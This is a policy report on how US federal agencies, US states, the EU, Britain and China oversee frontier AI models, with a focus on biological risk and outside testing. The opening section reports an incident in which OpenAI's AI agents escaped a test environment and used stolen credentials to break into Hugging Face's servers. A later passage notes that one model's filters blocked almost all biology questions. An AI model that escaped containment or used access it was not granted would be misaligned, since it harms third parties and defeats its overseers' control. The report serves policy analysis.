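### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe that is for them. It began with a cyber incident unrelated to pathogens. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

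News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI has said that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

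The three dispute that account, and they gave different accounts of the reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said he was told in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and responded that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's e-mail. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

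In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They worried that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep details of a misconduct case private, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining staff to guess what they may tell an evaluator. According to the letter, as reported by Forlini, current employees are already afraid to speak up. If that is true, outside reviews will suffer even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because cautious employees will answer testers' questions without volunteering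 problems the testers haven't thought to ask about.

OpenAI kept using outside testers, at least in biology. It gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, less than three weeks after the letter.

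## What can the US federal government require or block today?

An outside tester can publish a worrying result, but only a government could order the developer to delay a release. Congress hasn't given any federal agency the job of approving AI models, so officials rely on general powers over exports, purchasing and industry, and on voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026, the government used those general powers to take two leading models off the market because it was concerned about hacking, not pathogens.

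| Lever | Legal basis | Main agency | Does it reach biology? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Agreements that companies choose to sign | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Yes, if the company agrees | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its text covers only cyber ability | Not on paper |
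| Export controls | Normally the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Probably, though the June case concerned hacking | Yes, in effect |
| Purchasing conditions | Contract and procurement law | Each agency, above all the Pentagon | Only if an agency writes biology into the contract | No, only sales to the government |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law on industry and national defence | The president, through other agencies | It did from 2023 to January 2025 | Doubtful |

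### Testing by agreement

CAISI can't require anyone to give it access to a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements that gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements didn't provide for public reporting of the results and didn't include every leading developer.

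The Commerce Department expanded the arrangement in May 2026. The newer agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall, whose predecessor had reportedly lasted four days. Such turnover is a poor sign because CAISI's influence depends on companies trusting its judgement.

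This work can extend beyond hacking. Biosecurity has been one of CAISI's stated priorities since the Commerce Department gave the centre its present role in June 2025, and SecureBio has a contract with it. But the first benchmark from CAISI's research agreement with Scale AI covers chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that the benchmark tests how models handle questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or harm. Government specialists helped choose its scope and types of question. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the aim is to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry.

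A biology equivalent of DualChem would be useful, but it would have to arrive faster, because developers now replace their leading models every few months. Scale signed the agreement in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, in October 2026.

Unlike a private tester, CAISI belongs to the same department as the office in charge of export controls. If CAISI found that a model gave novices dangerous help with a virus, it could more easily bring its findings to officials with regulatory power. However, no public rule requires those officials to act on them.

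### An executive order about hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cyber abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. The Next Web reports that the first version would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate leading models. Trump rejected it on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI.

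The version Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, sets up a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic intelligence, decides which models are over the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
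3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't mention biology, pathogens or weapons of mass destruction, and it gives no task to a health agency. The closest it comes to medicine is listing rural hospitals among the organisations that should get help with cyber defence. A model could therefore be better at virology than any human and still not count as a covered frontier model, if it were mediocre at hacking.

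That gap matters less for general-purpose models, because the leading ones are improving at both hacking and biology. A model good enough at hacking to interest the NSA will often be good at biology too, and the government could use its 30 days to test for both, although the order doesn't call for biological tests. Specialised biological tools have little or no hacking ability, so the order wouldn't cover them at all.

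The Congressional Research Service points out other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about many models, their own systems become a target for spies. This risk matters in biology because a file describing exactly where a model gives dangerous help with pathogens would be worth stealing.

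### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 4 August, White House officials went over the resulting framework with the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting, and reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

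The public doesn't know whether the framework covers biology. The order that called for it specified only cyber ability, so a detailed set of biological tests is unlikely. Agencies could have added some, since the order required them to coordinate with others "as appropriate". If they did, vaccine researchers, biosafety specialists and rival developers have had no chance to tell them whether the tests are sound.

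Some secrecy is sensible, for the same reasons that SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and withholds hazardous details. But SecureBio publishes its rules, general methods and overall results, and the White House could do the same.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to direct Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably bar foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models altogether. The government then allowed a small group of approved cyber defenders to use Mythos again. Both models were available again on 1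 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, 12 days after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

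The published accounts link these events to hacking. Fable 5 was an unlikely target for intervention over biological risks anyway, because Anthropic's filters were blocking almost all of its users' biology questions.

The Commerce Department could probably do the same to a model that was dangerous in biology. Export rules already cover many pathogens and toxins, along with some laboratory equipment and technical know-how, so officials would be dealing with a more familiar subject than they were with Mythos. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review, so the department can move quickly.

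Export rules would be a crude way to prevent biological misuse, however. American laboratories employ many foreign scientists, and a ban based on nationality would cut them off from the model while leaving a malicious American citizen with full access. The June restriction stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans. Export rules also generally exempt published technology, so they would do little to restrict an open-weight model after its release.

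### Is this licensing in practice?

On paper, taking part is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Many observers think it works differently in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. In its view, the president now determines which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 just after the government had forced a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

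Reddy explains how the order itself encourages this. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, which makes cooperation commercially valuable. Developers could still ignore the framework, since nothing in it forces them to come forward, but Reddy finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

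The Center for American Progress calls the June intervention a stark contradiction of section 3(c), but the two may be legally compatible. The disclaimer limits only that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which would include the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order doesn't prevent agencies from using those powers to require a licence, although it doesn't create a licence requirement itself.

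Calling this "licensing" also gives the government slightly too much credit. An applicant for an ordinary licence, such as one to sell a medicine, can read the criteria, submit evidence, expect an answer and appeal against a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had few of these protections. The government showed that it can block a release, which is the most important part of an approval system, but it did so without the parts that make decisions predictable or fair. The events of June also offer little reassurance to a biologist who wants dangerous models held back, because nothing obliges the government to act next time.

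Much of the worry is about abuse. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it gives hypothetical examples of what officials could do without public rules. They could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model writes. It also cites the administration's long dispute with Anthropic as a reason not to give officials the benefit of the doubt.

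The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while officials with security clearance keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

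This is a good proposal for cyber risk, and it wouldn't require the government to publish the benchmark. But the federation recommends these centres for their experience in AI and cybersecurity, so a biological version would need different assessors. It would also need different trusted partners, because the people who most need a head start on a biological risk are vaccine developers, public health laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

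The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to do part of this.

### Conditions on what the government buys

Every federal agency can attach conditions to the AI it buys. Trump's order against "woke AI" in the federal government already sets conditions on what models write. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also directs national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. As a condition of purchase, an agency could also require a developer to have an outside body test its models for biological risk. This would probably need no new law.

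The money is modest, however. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million in 2025. Developers that investors value at more than $1 trillion could forgo that revenue. A contract condition may also cover only the version the government buys, so the public could get a different one.

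The Pentagon can also take the harsher step of labelling a company a "supply chain risk", which can shut it out of defence work, including as a supplier to other contractors. The administration has been fighting in federal court to apply this label to Anthropic, after a dispute in which the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In that case the government was punishing a developer that wanted tighter limits on how people used its models. The government can use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards as easily as to strengthen them, which is a reason not to rely on that power for biosecurity.

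### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders needed for national defence ahead of other customers' orders, and to supply information about their industry. The power over orders is poorly suited to stopping the release of an AI model, because it is meant to make companies produce things.

The power to collect information has been more useful. In October 2023, President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rough measure of computing power. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, reflecting a belief that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it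 specialised in biology.

The difference would have mattered for Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each unit of data. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion base pairs, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations (6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9 × 10^12). That is more than 20 times the biological threshold but about a fiftieth of the general one.

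Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. A future president could try to restore the reporting rule without waiting for Congress, though some lawyers doubt that the act authorizes it. If the rule returned, the government would learn about a dangerous biological model but would not gain the power to stop its release. The rule would still help, because officials can hardly use their other powers on a model they don't know about.

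### The White House accord

Biology does appear in the newest federal arrangement, which is also the weakest in law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy leading models:

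1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
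4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

For biology, the most promising part is that the first layer applies during training, not only after release. The external auditor could also help, especially at companies that have published little about outside testing. But checking whether the controls work as intended doesn't establish whether they are strict enough. For example, an auditor could confirm that xAI meets its one-in-20 target for restricted queries without considering whether that rate is too high.

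The accord sets no biological threshold, requires no test and has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

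Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei's description is more accurate. The accord commits six rivals to the same basic structure, and a later law could build on it, but for now a company that ignored it would face little beyond embarrassment.

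Trump told reporters that about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority.

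Ferguson's agency, the FTC, may have the closest thing to a means of enforcement. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise sometimes counts as deception. But these promises are so general that proving a company broke them would be hard.

### Experts on pathogens have little power over AI companies

None of the four officials named to the task force works in health or agriculture. The same is true of the leading roles in Executive Order 14409. The agencies that know most about pathogens and the agencies with influence over AI companies are mostly different ones:

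| Agency | Knowledge of pathogens | Influence over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Department of Agriculture | Extensive: they oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents | No power specific to AI |
| National Institutes of Health | Extensive: it funds and carries out research on infectious disease | Conditions on research grants, which large AI developers don't need |
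| Department of Defense | Extensive: it has its own biodefence laboratories | Buys AI and can try to exclude suppliers |
| Department of Homeland Security | Some, from its work on biological threats | A role in the executive order, through its cybersecurity agency |
| National Security Agency | Not its speciality | Decides which models are "covered" |
| Commerce Department | Some, from export controls on pathogens and from CAISI's testing | Export controls and testing agreements |

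The Pentagon comes closest to having both, but its biodefence scientists and the officials who buy AI work in separate parts of the department, and the order gives the Pentagon its role through the NSA. The Commerce Department has the strongest legal power and a testing centre, so it is probably the best place to start. It would need to borrow people who have worked with dangerous viruses, because export officials can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory.

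*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels together. Each level would have required safeguards, much as the CDC's biosafety levels specify the precautions a laboratory needs for an agent. The agencies would have six months to publish them.

Even without a new system, when a developer gives the government a model for up to 30 days, the NSA could invite the CDC and the military's biodefence laboratories to test it too, if the developer agrees and the staff have the right clearances. The order already allows coordination with other agencies. If those scientists found something alarming, the government would still have to choose between asking the company to wait, as it did with GPT-5.6, and using export controls.

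## What rules apply in US states, Europe, China and internationally?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make a company withdraw an AI model from the European market if the model poses a serious biological risk. No US law gives a federal agency that power. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require developers to disclose what they do. Britain relies on agreements with companies, and China requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, mainly to control political content. The treaty that bans biological weapons applies to governments and has no inspectors.

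| Rules | Who has duties | Biological risk covered | Who enforces them | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Making biological attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, though normally after launch |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers of leading models | In California, expert-level help with a weapon that could cause mass casualties | State officials | No |
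| United Kingdom | No law specific to leading models | None set in law | Nobody | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public | No separate biological category | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, by refusing registration |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments | Agents and toxins with no peaceful justification | No inspectorate, but governments can complain to the UN Security Council | No |

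### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models have *systemic risk*, a risk that comes with the most advanced models and could significantly affect public health, safety or society across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would qualify. American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU have the same duties as European ones, even if they publish the weights.

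The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk may not cover specialised biological tools. By the estimate given earlier, Evo 2 took about a fifth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold, but only if it is general-purpose, and it isn't obvious that a model of DNA is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine the same problem for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, and find the Act's wording ambiguous. They think it would be desirable for the duties to apply to the makers of ESM3 and similar models, who would then have to assess and reduce dual-use risks.

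### What companies tell the AI Office about pathogens

Companies with systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting these duties. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta hadn't signed by May 2026. Christoph expects companies that haven't signed to get more requests for information.

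According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must always assess four risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the Code defines as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by making weapons significantly more harmful or significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or release. The mention of accidents is welcome, since Pannu and colleagues criticised tests of "bioweapons planning" for leaving out people who meant no harm.

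There is no official biological threshold, however. Each company defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has only one biological threshold, so Google would need to add another if a Gemini model reached it. Each company also decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has promised not to continue developing, selling or using the model until it is.

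This is still self-assessment, but under the Code the company has to show its working to a regulator:

1. The company settles its safety framework at least two weeks before release, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling it.
2. By the day of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards.
3. After release, it normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something seriously weakens its argument that the model is safe.

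The Model Report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The examples could be more useful than the scores, because a virologist at the AI Office could judge from them whether the model's advice would work.

If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides a shorter interim report in the meantime. Europeans could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has all the biological evidence. But a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument must finish a new assessment before the change reaches users. This would probably apply if a company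 greatly loosened a biological filter that it had relied on to justify the release.

Signatories must also let qualified outsiders test the model. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for testers early and couldn't find any. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test, while SecureBio had about 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers must also be financially independent of the developer, and it isn't clear whether a small non-profit would qualify if the developer paid for its work.

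The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death and 15 for serious damage to someone's health. These periods start when the company learns its model was involved. A dangerous request that a filter blocked wouldn't count as a serious incident. Anthropic's five misuse cases might not have counted either, because there is no evidence that they injured anyone.

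The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if doing so helps assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The European Commission's Code encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but it doesn't limit how many harmless questions a filter may block. A company could therefore follow the Code and still offer a model that is of little use to virologists.

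### What the AI Office can do about a dangerous model

Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. The AI Office can demand documents, such as test results and Model Reports.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can ask for access to the source code.
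3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for a company that withholds documents or refuses access to its model.

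These powers are the closest thing to an approval system for biological risk in any jurisdiction covered here. However, a model can go on sale in the EU without prior approval unless the Commission blocks it, and the Commission may still be reviewing the evidence when the model launches.

The European Commission also prefers to talk first. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if these aren't sufficient. If a company offers to fix a problem during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Talking first is probably the best approach to a problem like a low refusal rate on virology questions, because a formal case might take longer than the model's time on the market. It would be much less suitable if a model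 were already giving novices dangerous help.

Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people. The unit that oversees these models is small, and few independent experts are qualified to assess them. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The nearest precedent for the office's enforcement is how the Commission has enforced its rules for large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several big companies within months but fined none in the first year.

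A withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so someone in Texas or Kenya could keep using the model. If the company had published the weights, people in Europe who had already downloaded them would also still have working copies.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these rules will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead as planned.

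### GovAI's criticisms

On 19 October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argued that the rules leave companies too much discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. This causes three problems:

- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. An official who wanted to know whether Claude or Gemini gave novices more help with virology might have no common measure.
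- Evaluations concentrate on the standard version that a company offers to outside customers. They give less consistent attention to other versions, such as those for vetted scientists, even though a company may remove some of the safeguards from these.
- The AI Office sees little of how companies watch for new biological risks, pass worrying findings to senior staff and respond to them, both before and after release.

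GovAI makes nine recommendations, which fall into five priority areas:

1. Evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access versions.
2. Set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release.
3. Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including when people try to defeat them.
4. Link each capability threshold to a named response.
5. Report biological uplift in a standard format.

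Evaluating trusted-access versions seems the most urgent of these, because a report on the public version would give the AI Office almost no information about what someone could do with a vetted scientist's account.

Clear rules on biological incidents would also fill a gap in the Code, whose deadlines depend mainly on harm that has already happened. Regulators need to hear about a pathogen threat while somebody is still planning it. A company might reasonably worry that reporting every virologist who seems suspicious would violate the privacy of many innocent people, so the rules would need a sensible threshold for reporting.

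Linking thresholds to specific responses would make it easier to hold a company to its commitments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an official could argue for months about whether a particular filter does. A list of specific protections would settle such disputes sooner, but it could become outdated quickly, as biological benchmarks have. A standard format for reporting uplift could also become outdated, but it would still be an improvement because the AI Office can revise a common format more easily than it can reconcile a dozen private ones.

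Developers could adopt much of this now, but some of the recommendations would require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code. GovAI has something to gain from more testing, since it belongs to the consortium in which SecureBio is developing biological tests for the office, but it also has good reason to know what the companies' reports leave out.

### California, New York and Illinois

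California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the paperwork, but a small company with a very capable model would have fewer duties than a large one with a less capable model. The computing threshold may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

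For a risk to count as *catastrophic* under the law, a model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. One way it might do so is by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. Information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count, so the definition covers only the extra help a model gives, known as uplift. Unlike the European Code, the definition doesn't mention accidents, so it mostly doesn't cover cases where a model helps a well-meaning researcher make something dangerous.

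A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can change the framework at any time, but if the change is significant, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

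California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that released a model in breach of its own biological safeguards could therefore pay a fine and keep selling the model. The fine would be small for a company with billions in revenue, though the publicity might hurt it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

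The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the prohibition. The prohibition wouldn't have created an approval system, but it would have given the state's lawyers grounds to challenge a release, which neither state now has.

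Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The audits could be the most valuable part of the three laws for biosecurity, because someone outside the company would regularly review what it does. But auditors will have trouble keeping up as companies revise their frameworks and replace their models. An annual audit would cover decisions about several models, some already retired. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with weak biological rules could pass easily.

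In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Auditors also need to know some biology, so the certificate will mean more in that field if the state checks that an evaluator employs somebody who has worked with pathogens.

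A state can also go to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge agreed, Florida would have stopped a developer even though it has no licensing law. But court cases are slow and unpredictable, and a judge is no better able than an export official to assess a virology test.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

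British law does not require developers to get a licence or wait for an official opinion before releasing a model. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement. Older laws still apply to what people do with a model's answers. For example, developing a biological weapon is a crime under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, whether or not the person used a chatbot.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, describes the government's newest project, an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to help defend Britain against biological threats. The lab will start by working to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Its partners include Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies.

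The headline figure of £300 million includes £100 million from the government. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Much of the companies' share will be their own products, which the lab can't use to buy equipment or pay staff. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will collaborate on research.

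The announcement gives the lab no role in deciding whether companies may release their models. That may be a good thing, because the lab will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for some of its most important tools. The lab could still limit the damage from a developer's mistake by helping Britain spot outbreaks sooner and produce vaccines faster. Its scientists will also learn what the models can do in real biological work, and the AI Security Institute would be wise to consult them.

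### China's rules on chatbots and laboratories

China is the only major AI power where companies routinely need officials' agreement before offering a chatbot to the public. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include the main chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system. The national standard for these assessments focuses on prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. It bans content that promotes terrorism but has no separate category for help with pathogens.

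China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its official guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, in September 2025. The framework warns that extremists might use AI models, particularly those that can also search other documents, to learn how to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because the models' broad training text includes basic knowledge about them. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. This is sound advice, but the framework contains no biological threshold or penalty.

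China's Biosecurity Law, binding since April 2021, deals with laboratories. It prohibits the development of biological weapons and sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it with the authorities. The same rules would apply if a scientist used a chatbot to plan the experiment. The law came before modern chatbots and doesn't require anyone to assess an AI model.

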